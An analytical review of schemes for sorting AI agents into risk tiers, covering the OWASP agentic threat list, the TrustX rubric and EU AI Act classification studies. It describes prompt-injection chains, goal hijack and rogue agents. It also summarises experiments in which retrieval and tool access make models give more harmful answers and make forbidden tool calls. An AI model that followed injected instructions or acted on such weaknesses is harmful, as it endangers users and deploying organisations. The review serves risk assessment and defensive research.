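Next, the team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and drops those below its organisation's thresholds. Khoo and colleagues apply this method to two hypothetical agents. Researcher, which searches the web and writes reports, has 38 applicable risks. Of these, 10 meet the thresholds, and they come with 17 controls. Vibe Coder, which builds small web applications for people who can't program, can run code, edit files and change system settings. It has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 meet the thresholds.

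The increase from 38 to 48 reflects the second agent's wider capabilities. The increase from 10 to 25 reflects both those capabilities and the lower likelihood threshold, 3 instead of 4, that Khoo and colleagues gave Vibe Coder's owner. Two companies with identical agents could therefore manage different numbers of risks.

The framework sorts controls, rather than whole agents, into three tiers: a mandatory minimum, a standard set that teams should adopt or adapt, and best practices recommended for high-risk systems.

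A system's capabilities determine which risks a team considers, but its use also helps determine which of them the team must address. Khoo and colleagues tell organisations scoring these risks to consider the domain, the use case, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is. They contrast office productivity tools with hiring and performance assessment, where the consequences are more serious.

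GovTech's *For AI Developers* scores the risks of an actual system, a fact-checker made up of six agents. Of the 35 risks it assesses, six remain after scoring, and four of those involve prompt injection. The risk of deleting database files gets the lowest possible score because the architecture gives the agents read-only access. The risk of giving unqualified medical or legal advice also falls below the threshold, partly because only staff use the tool. A public version with the same architecture might need a different score.

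### The OWASP list

OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed. The list covers ten kinds of threat:

1. Goal hijack, in which an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do
2. Misuse of tools
3. Abuse of identity and privileges
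4. Weaknesses in the supply chain of components
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Poisoned memory or context
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents, which act against their original purpose

Several entries depend on architecture. An agent that works alone sends no messages to other agents that an attacker could forge, and one that cannot run code is much less exposed to the fifth threat. The security company Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* highlights the list's principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as its task requires.

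But the list ranks threats rather than systems, so a company that wanted tiers would have to build them itself. Counting how many of the ten threats apply to an agent would be a poor method because the threats are connected, and one poisoned web page would account for four of them. Straiker's *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI*, another vendor's guide, describes such a chain, in which a hijacked goal leads to misuse of a tool, the failure spreads, and people miss it because they trust the agent's confident output.

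### The TrustX rubric

The TrustX rubric goes further than either list by producing a tier. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents the rubric, which is meant for organisations that build their own agents. An assessor gives the agent a score of 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The table describes the lowest and highest scores and shows how Liu and colleagues score a typical tool-using agent, one that calls outside software services while a person monitors it and can intervene.

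| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole enterprise | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Can carry out full transactions | 2 |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 3 |
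| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The whole enterprise or the public | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | No aggregation | Combines data across sessions or infers new facts | 2 |
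| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external routes | 3 |

The twelve scores add up to 25, an average of 2.08. Liu and colleagues then apply three rules. An agent is low-risk if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5. It is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is high-risk if any dimension scores 3, or if it is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. A borderline agent can also move from low to medium risk if it is at level 3 or 4. The tool-using agent is high-risk because it scores 3 for system reach and for data egress paths.

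Liu and colleagues say that the average score helps separate low from medium risk, but under their rules it never affects the result. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, and any score of 2 already makes the agent at least medium-risk, while any score of 3 makes it high-risk. Apart from the separate rule for autonomy levels, the agent's highest score determines its tier.

This produces some odd orderings. An agent that scores 2 on all twelve dimensions has a total of 24 and is medium-risk, while an agent that scores 3 on one dimension and 1 on the other eleven has a total of 14 and is high-risk. Liu and colleagues defend this as deliberate. They believe that no number of safe properties should offset a dangerous one, which an average could hide. This makes sense for some combinations. For example, an agent's lack of memory doesn't protect a company if the agent can make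 irreversible payments.

The tier also determines which measures an agent needs. Low-risk agents need basic ones such as documentation and audit logs, and medium-risk agents also need measures such as a kill switch. High-risk agents may need outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and approval from the company's board.

### How well the top tier separates agents

Liu and colleagues describe access to third-party services as a defining property of tool-using agents. Since that access alone scores 3, the rubric puts most tool-using agents in the top tier. An agent that uses an outside service to look up the weather is in the same tier as one that uses it to transfer money. If the tool-using agent in the table had only internal tools and scored 2 instead of 3 on its two highest-scoring dimensions, its total would fall only from 25 to 23, but it would become medium-risk.

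Of the seven types of agent in the rubric's examples, Liu and colleagues score four as high-risk, three as medium-risk and none as low-risk. Even a coding assistant that only suggests the next few words is medium-risk, because it retains session memory and has access to internal code.

The count should arguably be five. Liu and colleagues define transaction agents as able to carry out financial or commercial actions, but they score their example 1 for action authority, which is the score for read-only or advisory systems. Under the rubric, an agent that can complete purchases should score 3, which would put it in the top tier.

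A rule based on the highest score also becomes less selective with each added dimension. If, hypothetically, each of 12 dimensions independently had a 10% chance of scoring 3, the top tier would contain 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, of agents, and its lift could not exceed about 1.4. Actual scores are probably correlated, since highly autonomous agents often have wide access too, which would make the top tier smaller. Still, the seven examples give little reason to expect a selective tier.

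Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is too strict. They cite ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features and which they credit with large gains in efficiency. They reply that an early warning lets developers add safeguards and leads to better products in the long run. That could justify reviewing many agents once, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has time for only a few. The reviewer could use the total score to rank the agents, but it doesn't affect their tier.

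The rubric also isn't purely architectural. A score for data sensitivity depends partly on what the agent is for, because a clinical tool handles patient records and a recipe tool does not. Liu and colleagues' example of a decision-support system averages only 1.42, and a person makes every final decision. But it is classed as high-risk solely because some such systems work with regulated clinical or financial data. If this tier turned out to predict harm, the reason might be the sector rather than the architecture.

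Yet the rubric's risk rating leaves out the most direct facts about use. A separate checklist records whether the agent makes credit decisions or handles personal information, but the answers affect only which controls the rubric recommends. A tool that ranks job applicants could be rated medium- or high-risk depending on whether the assessor treats CVs as confidential or regulated data, because its use in hiring does not determine the rating.

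### Schemes that combine architecture and use

Some schemes explicitly classify risk by both architecture and application. Otten and colleagues designed a grid for companies that use language models in engineering. It combines four levels of autonomy, from assisting a user to full automation, with three levels of impact, based on how badly a wrong output could affect a product or the company. Each combination has one of four risk levels, from minimal to high.

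In one of their examples, a model checks whether engineering requirements are clear and complete, and suggests new wording. An engineer must accept each change, so autonomy is level 1. A bad change could affect later design work, so the impact is medium, and the risk on the grid is low. In the other example, a model decides whether a particular law applies to a situation described by someone with little legal training. That user can't check the answer, so the system counts as fully automated. A mistake could lead to legal violations, and the risk on the grid is high.

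The grid closely matches the formula for expected harm. Otten and colleagues compare impact to severity in industrial safety standards, and autonomy to controllability, the chance for a person to step in. They treat exposure as how widely people use the model and leave it out of the grid. They conclude that risk "is not a fixed property of the model itself". Their two examples illustrate the method but cannot test it, since both autonomy and impact are higher in the legal example.

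They also suggest having a legal expert verify the second system's answers, which would reduce its autonomy and could reduce its risk level. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk tier.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rate systems on four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of the domain, and declared purpose and demonstrated safety. A system is placed in the highest of three tiers that any axis gives it, and the tier determines who may have access to it. A stated purpose can raise the tier but never lower it, so a developer can't get a lower tier by describing a powerful agent as an educational product. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a consistent statement of purpose can keep a system out of the high-risk tier. Toh and Jain's rule has the same drawback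 as the TrustX rubric, which is that each added axis can move systems up but not down.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a weighted score for banks that lets strengths offset weaknesses:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the potential impact of a bad output, from 1 to 10, and A is autonomy, from 1 to 5. T is the sum of the weights assigned to the agent's tools, which range from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as executing trades. T has a maximum of 20. The highest possible score, R, is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in the top tier, and those that score below 15.2 are in the lowest.

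The cap stops a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One simulated agent, which indexes documents with 60 read-only tools, has an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Its score is R = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, which keeps it in the lowest tier. A simulated agent that executes trades has the highest impact and autonomy and scores 35.2. The formula separates these two agents far better than a rule that puts every widely connected agent in the top tier.

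The number of tools alone can raise an agent's tier unless its impact and autonomy are low, although Narayanan and Nagaraj claim to have proved that it never can. For example, an agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 4 scores 12 without tools. Adding 20 read-only internal tools raises its score to 16 and moves it from the lowest tier to the middle one.

A more serious problem is that human approval keeps the formula's score low even when the potential impact is high. If a person must approve every action, A is 1, so even with the maximum impact and tool score, R is only 6 + 8 = 14. An agent that recommends whether to give someone a loan would always be in the lowest tier if an officer approved each decision. The EU AI Act would normally put the same agent in its high-risk tier.

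### NIST's overlays and Singapore's governance framework

Two government projects are easy to mistake for architecture-based tiers. NIST, the US standards institute, is writing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular technologies. It renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The project covers generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers.

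These categories are largely architectural, but none ranks above another. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* puts CV review and credit underwriting, two uses that the EU AI Act singles out, in the same predictive category as recommendation services. The most recent draft that NIST lists, the *COSAiS Predictive AI Annotated Outline* (January 2026), assumes that an organisation already has the standard controls for moderate-impact systems. The overlay would add to those controls without calculating a new risk level.

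IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is separate from GovTech's capability framework, also does not sort agents into tiers. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, launched it in January and revised it in May. The framework describes agents by their action-space, meaning what their tools and permissions allow them to do, and by their autonomy. An agent confined to an isolated test environment has a smaller action-space than one that can change records in outside systems. Autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how closely people are involved, from approving every action to reviewing records afterwards.

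IMDA tells organisations assessing risk to consider these properties and whether an action is reversible. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, a guide for companies entering the market, the factors also include the domain's tolerance for error and the agent's access to sensitive data. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that the framework groups the harms a malfunction can cause, such as unauthorised actions and data breaches, and has no equivalent of the EU's risk categories. Each organisation must decide how much weight to give each factor.

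### The case for tiers based on architecture

Developers know an agent's tools and permissions before they launch it, so they can classify even a general assistant without guessing how customers will use it. Khoo and colleagues suggest that developers declare capabilities on a simple form, which a central team can then audit. Outside regulators benefit less because they would need access to the system to check the form. Some facts are hard to confirm even with access. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent's code may not show how people interact with it in practice.

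Classifying a system by architecture also suggests remedies more directly than classifying it by sector. If an agent reads web pages, a developer can filter them. If it can delete records, the developer can remove that permission or keep a backup that the agent can't reach. Khoo and colleagues' risk register explicitly links risks to controls, though they leave it to future research to establish whether these are the right ones.

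The strongest argument for classifying by architecture is that a general-purpose agent may have no single purpose, but it has a definite set of permissions at any moment. The shop's coding agent would probably score 3 for reversibility in the TrustX rubric and so be high-risk, whatever its provider said it was for. Permissions also change less often than tasks, so a company wouldn't have to reclassify an agent each time its task changed.

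### Changing settings, chosen weights and sensitive uses

An employee can change a tool's permissions from read-only to read-and-write in seconds, which leaves the agent's tier out of date. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric gives only a snapshot and advise organisations to reapply it after significant changes. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a new tool that can alter a database may invalidate the agent's certificate.

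Narayanan and Nagaraj offer a more practical solution for companies that keep their agents' configurations as files. Software scans the files after every change, recalculates the score and blocks any agent that has not passed the tests for its tier. It also checks whether the model's provider has released a new version, which can alter an agent's behaviour even if the company changes nothing. This answers most of the objection within a well-run organisation, but a regulator would find it much harder to track thousands of configurations. Use-based tiers face the same objection, because a typed request can turn a document summariser into a tool for ranking applicants.

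Another objection is that the designers of these schemes chose their scores and weights by judgement. In the TrustX rubric, either long-term memory or irreversible action leads to the top tier, but the evidence behind the rubric does not show that the two are equally dangerous. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the values 0.6 and 0.4, and they say that a real bank would have to calibrate the cap on tools against its own data. The lists in use-based laws also rest on judgement, so this objection does not favour either basis. However, legislators can openly defend a choice about whose interests deserve protection, while a number such as 2.08 looks like a measurement and needs evidence to support it.

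Designers can reduce guesswork by drawing on past incidents. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) derives 29 groups of technical weaknesses from more than 1,200 incident records. Its score starts with likelihood and impact, then adjusts for sector, applicable rules, technical exposure and deployment conditions. However, incident records still lack the exposure data needed to estimate likelihood.

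The hardest objection to classifying by architecture is that a very simple system can do serious harm, like the chatbot in the hiring office. A chatbot with no memory or tools would have little autonomy and few capabilities, but it might also wrongly tell a doctor that two drugs are safe to take together. It might reach the top tier of the TrustX rubric because of sensitive data, but not if the doctor left out the patient's details, even though the danger would be the same.

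Defenders of architecture-based tiers can reply that a person still makes the decision, and that doctors and recruiters have professional duties to check advice. This is a fair point when they have the time and knowledge to check it, but Otten and colleagues' legal example shows how easily a user can lack both. Hybrid schemes instead add a score for impact or domain. This covers the chatbot, but only because the scheme no longer relies on architecture alone. It also makes the scheme harder to test, because a hospital agent with write access may be in the top tier for both its access and its domain. To find out which one predicts harm, researchers would need the separate scores as well as the final tier.

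## Can people and software apply the categories consistently?

A tier cannot predict harm if a system's placement in it depends mainly on who does the classifying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct top tier contains 100 of 1,000 systems and half of all incidents, which gives it a lift of 5. An assessor recognises 70% of those systems and wrongly adds 10% of the others. The assessor's top tier then contains 160 systems and, if the mistakes are unrelated to which systems have incidents, 40% of the incidents. Its lift is only 2.5, even though the tier's definition has not changed.

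Two assessors with these error rates would agree on about 80% of the systems if they made their mistakes independently. But they would agree on about 73% by chance, because both leave most systems out of the top tier. Researchers therefore prefer measures that count only agreement beyond chance. Kappa, one such measure, would be only 0.24 here out of a possible 1. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) recommends it when some ratings are missing or the number of raters varies.

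High agreement among assessors does not make a tier useful. They would agree perfectly on tiers based on the first letter of a system's name, but those tiers would not predict risk. The level of agreement only sets an upper limit on how well a tier can predict it.

The limit matters because the EU AI Act's classification system relies on providers to assess their own systems, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. It also affects research on past incidents, including RiskNet's labels for the Act's tiers and other collections' ratings of autonomy.

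### The CSET experiment

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of category is *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), an early study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American policy research group. It tested four frameworks that CSET had developed in discussions with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security. In two surveys in late 2020, 361 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, made 1,831 classifications. Only 13% of them said they were highly familiar with AI.

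Each respondent read short descriptions of three to five systems, such as a missile defence system that fires interceptors by itself, or a system that recommends whether to grant a loan but leaves the decision to a person. Frameworks A, B and C covered only autonomy and impact, while framework D covered nine properties. Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same answer, and accurate if that answer also matched the experts'.

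The results for Framework D, which respondents applied to seven systems, were as follows.

| Property | Part of the framework | Systems classified consistently (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial sector | Context | 4 |
| Impact on people | Context | 5 |
| Whether the activity is critical | Context | 5 |
| Type of user | Context | 5 |
| How the system collects data | Input | 3 |
| Structure of the data | Input | 2 |
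| How the model acquired its capabilities | Model | 1 |
| Task, such as recognition or forecasting | Output | 6 |
| Autonomy | Output | 1 |

Respondents classified deployment context better than most technical properties. Task was an exception, perhaps because a description of what a system does usually names its task. Autonomy was among the hardest properties to classify. Respondents rated it consistently for only one system, a tool that predicts drug interactions for scientists to evaluate, and 76% of its raters chose medium autonomy, while the experts had chosen low.

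These rows are not strictly comparable because the questions had different numbers of possible answers. It is easier to agree on a yes-or-no question about critical activities than on a choice among four levels of autonomy. Framework C gives a fairer comparison because both its scales had three levels. Respondents using it rated impact consistently for five of eight systems, but autonomy for only two. On average, respondents matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings and 48% of autonomy ratings, compared with about a third expected from guessing.

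Framework C was also the best of the three short frameworks. Framework A's levels of autonomy were "high", "medium", "low" and "none", and Framework B's were "significant", "some" and "minimal". Framework C's labels describe what the system does. A system with "action" autonomy acts without a person, one with "decision" autonomy makes a recommendation that a person must carry out, and one with "perception" autonomy flags information for a person to evaluate. Users can therefore classify a system by who does the next step instead of judging its degree of autonomy.

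The labels may not fully explain Framework C's better results. Framework C also had shorter definitions than Framework A, and Aiken tested it later and on fewer systems. Framework B shared the shorter definitions, and the people who used it were individually about as accurate as those who used Framework C. Respondents also gave fewer consistent and accurate answers when they used Framework A without a summary table.

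The respondents had only a paragraph about each system, so their answers don't show that architecture is inherently harder to classify. Aiken points out that classifying technical properties requires more information than the public usually has. An engineer who can inspect an agent's permissions is in a much better position to classify it. Expertise alone may not be enough, though. Eleven US government staff who took the survey were also more consistent about impact (57% of classifications) than autonomy (29%), but a group this small is weak evidence.

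Classifying systems by context also required judgement. One system only scored the quality of face photographs for developers of facial recognition, yet 64% of respondents said it posed a risk to fundamental rights. Aiken suspects that public debate about facial recognition influenced them.

The frameworks also predate today's agents. None of them included questions about tools, memory or hosting, and identifying a system's sector is much easier than deciding whether a CV summariser qualifies for an exemption under the EU AI Act. Later studies have mostly tested classification into the Act's risk tiers.

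### Agreement on the EU tiers

*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement directly. Sixteen people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with legal backgrounds, were asked to place eight systems in the four risk tiers of the Act's 2021 draft. Four systems were obvious cases that the draft discussed, and four were cases that earlier literature had called difficult. Each participant classified half the systems using the legal text and the other half using a decision tree, a chart of questions leading to a tier.

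With the text alone, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 for the obvious cases and 0.23 for the difficult ones. Values below 0.67 are usually too low to support even tentative conclusions. The decision tree raised agreement on the obvious cases to 0.44 but lowered it on the difficult ones to 0.09, barely above chance. Participants with legal backgrounds agreed most on the obvious cases without the tree, but their alpha was only 0.51.

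The disagreements were often about values. A system that recognises patients' emotions belonged in the high-risk tier, but nearly half of those using the tree put it in the limited-risk tier because they saw it as helping patients without seriously affecting their rights. For a tool that predicts reoffending, participants disagreed about whether former offenders were a "vulnerable group". If they were, the tool would be a banned practice.

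Some of this disagreement may come from the tree's first question, which was whether a system could significantly harm fundamental rights and the Union's values. That is far more open-ended than checking a list of uses. With about eight ratings per case under each condition, a few different answers could have changed the results noticeably. The test therefore shows that experts could disagree badly about the draft, but it does not reliably measure how much they would disagree about the final Act.

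The evidence on the final Act shows where people struggle but not how often they agree. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a large industrial company used a web tool to classify AI systems. The first 11 worked under observation, and half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool alone. Of the other 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about product law, which requires knowing whether any of about 20 other EU laws calls for an independent check.

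Schnitzer and colleagues also found that people classified systems more confidently when the purpose was clear, and struggled with systems that had many functions or were still in development. This is a particular problem for general-purpose agents. Several participants misclassified systems as banned because they considered possible misuse, when the question was about intended use.

The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, which include many worked examples, may make classification more consistent. In Schnitzer and colleagues' study, users consulted definitions and examples more than any other kind of help. But nobody appears to have repeated the agreement test using the guidelines.

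People can apply legal categories more consistently when they are sorting provisions of a fixed text and don't have to work out a product's purpose. For *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three categories. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, and overall agreement was substantial.

### How many systems have an unclear tier

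The number of systems that even a specialist team cannot classify also indicates how much room there is for disagreement. In March 2023, the German organisation appliedAI published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, which covers 106 systems for ordinary business functions such as marketing, purchasing and recruitment. Under the 2021 and 2022 drafts of the Act, 18% of the systems were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear. One system might have been banned. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases were resolved.

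The uncertainty varied greatly by business function. AppliedAI rated nine of the ten human resources systems high-risk, but could not determine the risk tier of seven of the ten accounting and finance systems. Many difficulties concerned what a use covers. For instance, it was unclear whether software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance counts as a safety component if it is not part of the machine.

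Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, classified a different set of German systems under the 2021 draft. They concluded that the draft would regulate about 30% of these systems, and often found it unclear whether a provision applied. Neither sample was representative.

A larger study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), used the final Act to classify 628 German AI startups by the riskiest product each one offered. Reviewers could not classify 69 of them (11%). Of the rest, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. The fall in unclear cases from 40% to 11% does not show that the final law is clearer, because the two studies covered different kinds of product and the later one ignored the exemptions for minor tasks, which are among the hardest parts of the Act to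 apply.

In unclear cases, a use-based risk tier can depend on technical details as much as an autonomy rating does. For example, software that plans shifts could be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers but high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics. A public description may omit which data the software uses, so an outside assessor would have to guess.

### Software that assigns tiers

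Software could make classification more uniform, since every provider could use the same program. The appliedAI Institute tried this by having five language models vote on each product before two reviewers checked the result. The models' label matched the reviewers' final label for 89.6% of the 559 startups that received a tier.

This figure probably overstates how well the models would match independent experts, because the reviewers saw the models' labels first and the figure excludes unclassifiable startups. The errors were also lopsided. The models labeled 197 startups high-risk, and the reviewers kept 142 of those labels and changed 55, 49 of them to low-risk. They did not move any startup up into the high-risk tier. Either the models were very cautious or the reviewers were reluctant to look for risks that the models had missed. The institute does not report how often the two reviewers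 agreed, so readers cannot tell whether the software was less consistent than people.

In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues tested a classifier on 339 written scenarios. The classifier retrieved relevant articles of the Act and gave them to a language model, which chose a risk tier. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of systems placed in a tier that belong there) with recall (the share of systems belonging in a tier that are placed there). F1 is low if either is low.

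| Tier | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| High-risk | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Limited risk | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Minimal risk | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

The program recognised most prohibited and high-risk scenarios but put 71% of the minimal-risk ones in a higher tier. Davvetas and colleagues attribute this to the Act's lack of an explicit boundary between limited and minimal risk. Participants in Hanif and colleagues' study also had trouble telling these two tiers apart when they classified a speech transcription tool.

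The benchmark's own definitions may have added to the confusion. Davvetas and colleagues based their definition of limited risk partly on Article 10, which sets data governance requirements for high-risk systems. A program that applied the Act correctly could therefore be marked wrong.

The good scores for the upper tiers are also easier to achieve than they would be with real products, because Davvetas and colleagues had another language model write the scenarios from the Act's categories and told it to make each prohibited scenario clearly break a rule. In one scenario, the product's stated purpose is to influence shoppers "without their conscious awareness", which is close to the wording of the ban. A real company would describe the same product as personalised advertising. Human checks of the scenarios were limited, and Davvetas and colleagues say legal experts still need to validate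 them.

They used a fairly small model and present the test as a demonstration, so stronger models may do better. But specialist software is not always an improvement. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports on a 2026 competition with 110 questions about the Act, in which only two of five purpose-built assistants consistently beat general-purpose ones. The competition tested answers about the law and had no separate task for assigning tiers to products.

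### The missing test of architecture rubrics

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had several people independently score the same agents on an architecture-based risk rubric. The closest is *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), for which a panel of technical and business staff scored agent platforms from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. The dimensions measured capability, not risk, and nobody kept the individual scores, so the panel's level of agreement can't be calculated.

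This gap matters for rubrics that use the highest score, such as TrustX, because small disagreements can change the tier. Suppose an agent deserves a 2 on all twelve dimensions, and an assessor has a 5% chance of giving each one a 3 by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about 46% of assessors (1 − 0.95¹²) would make at least one and call the agent high-risk. The rest would call it medium-risk, even though assessors would get 95% of the scores right on average. Such errors are much less likely to lower the tier of an agent that deserves a 3 on several dimensions, because an assessor would have to miss all of them.

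Actual error rates could be much higher or lower than 5%, and they probably differ by dimension. Software can often read from an agent's configuration whether it can delete records, but deciding how far a failure would spread, or whether its effects are reversible, takes judgement. Even in the TrustX rubric's own example, an agent that makes purchases gets the score meant for read-only systems.

Nobody has tested whether architecture-based tiers are more or less consistent than the EU's. The CSET results suggest that autonomy ratings would be a weak point, but they came from members of the public who read a paragraph about each system. Engineers with full access to an agent might agree almost perfectly about its permissions and still disagree about its autonomy, particularly if a person must approve its actions but rarely reviews them.

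## Controlled experiments that change the architecture or the task

Experimenters avoid most of these classification problems because they build the systems they test. A researcher can give the same model the same request with and without a payment tool and count the failures in each case. If nothing else differs, the tool accounts for any difference in the number of failures. Incident reports seldom allow this comparison because the organisations involved differ in much more than the permissions they give their agents.

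In terms of the earlier formula, experiments mainly measure the chance of failure. They provide little information about exposure outside the laboratory, and most give trivial and disastrous failures equal weight. Most also involve someone trying to cause the failure, either a user who asks for something harmful or an outsider who plants instructions in a document. Failures without an attacker may follow a different pattern.

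### Retrieval

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents. Each model answered once from memory and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. Another model judged whether the answers were unsafe. Most models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for five of the models.

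| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Documents with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, so harmful documents can't explain the whole increase. An and colleagues found that models sometimes used harmless facts for a harmful purpose, or added knowledge that they had withheld when answering without documents. Only the retrieval version instructed the model to answer solely from the documents, so the experiment tests a typical retrieval system as a whole and does not isolate the effect of the documents.

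The choice of model mattered more than retrieval. Weighting the last two columns by how often each case occurred gives GPT-4o an overall rate of 12.8% with retrieval (0.947 × 11.4 + 0.053 × 38.3), about 9 percentage points higher than without it. By the same calculation, the rates with retrieval ranged from 1.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38.8% for Zephyr, a model without safety training. None of the TrustX rubric's twelve dimensions covers the choice of model.

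In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (September 2026), Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the effect of the documents' content from the effect of having documents at all. They chose the documents themselves and gave them to five open-weight models along with 346 harmful questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 6.4% of the questions correctly with no documents and 41.3% when a document contained the answer. It answered 4.3% correctly when the documents covered the same topic but lacked the answer, and 0.3% when they were unrelated.

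All five models gave the most harmful responses when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were related but lacked the answer, Phi 4 and Qwen 2.5 were less safe than they were without documents, while the other three models were about as safe or safer. The earlier finding that harmless documents make models less safe therefore seems to hold only for some models. A rubric that records only whether a system uses retrieval would also not distinguish document collections that contain dangerous answers from those that don't.

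A model's refusal rate can also depend on the agent framework it uses to search. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen 2.5 3B refused 96% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with the web, but it refused 82% when it searched the web through a different agent framework. The study concludes that safety consistently declines as access widens, but GPT-4o-mini refused 85% of the same requests with Wikipedia and 89% with the web.

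Other tests of search agents found similar increases in harmful answers. In *SafeSearch* (2025), the safest model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.9% to 11.2% when it ran as a search agent. Letting the model control its own searches may add little further harm. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) compared eight models that searched as agents with the same models when software placed web pages in their input. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the agents averaged 2.66 and the simpler systems 2.47. The eight agents ranged from 1.67 to 3.45, so the difference between the best and worst models was more than nine times the average difference between the two designs.

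### Tools

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares how Llama 3.1 8B responds to the same harmful requests when it runs as a chatbot and when it runs as an agent with tools. The model refused 58% of the requests as a chatbot and only 3% as an agent.

To find the cause, they added the agent's parts one at a time and measured how clearly the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The chatbot scored 0.927. The score fell to 0.740 once the input included tool descriptions in the usual machine-readable format. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text with the same content raised it to 0.885. Keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to 0.776. So the format caused most of the drop, perhaps because training teaches models to respond to it by acting.

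Pan and colleagues then built a safeguard that judges each request against plain-text descriptions before the agent can act. It raised the average refusal rate across four models from 23.8% to 70.6%. The agents had the same tools and permissions with and without the safeguard, so a list of their capabilities would be the same for both versions.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models with requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. It measured how often each model, when given tools, made a forbidden tool call in response to harmful requests it had refused in chat. Command R 7B did so for 10% of these requests and Qwen3 14B for 52%. The tool versions of the requests named specific tools, so the wording changed as well as the architecture. Llama 3.1 70B's rate fell from 37% with a neutral system prompt (the developer's standing instructions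 to the model) to 11% with a safety reminder in the prompt.

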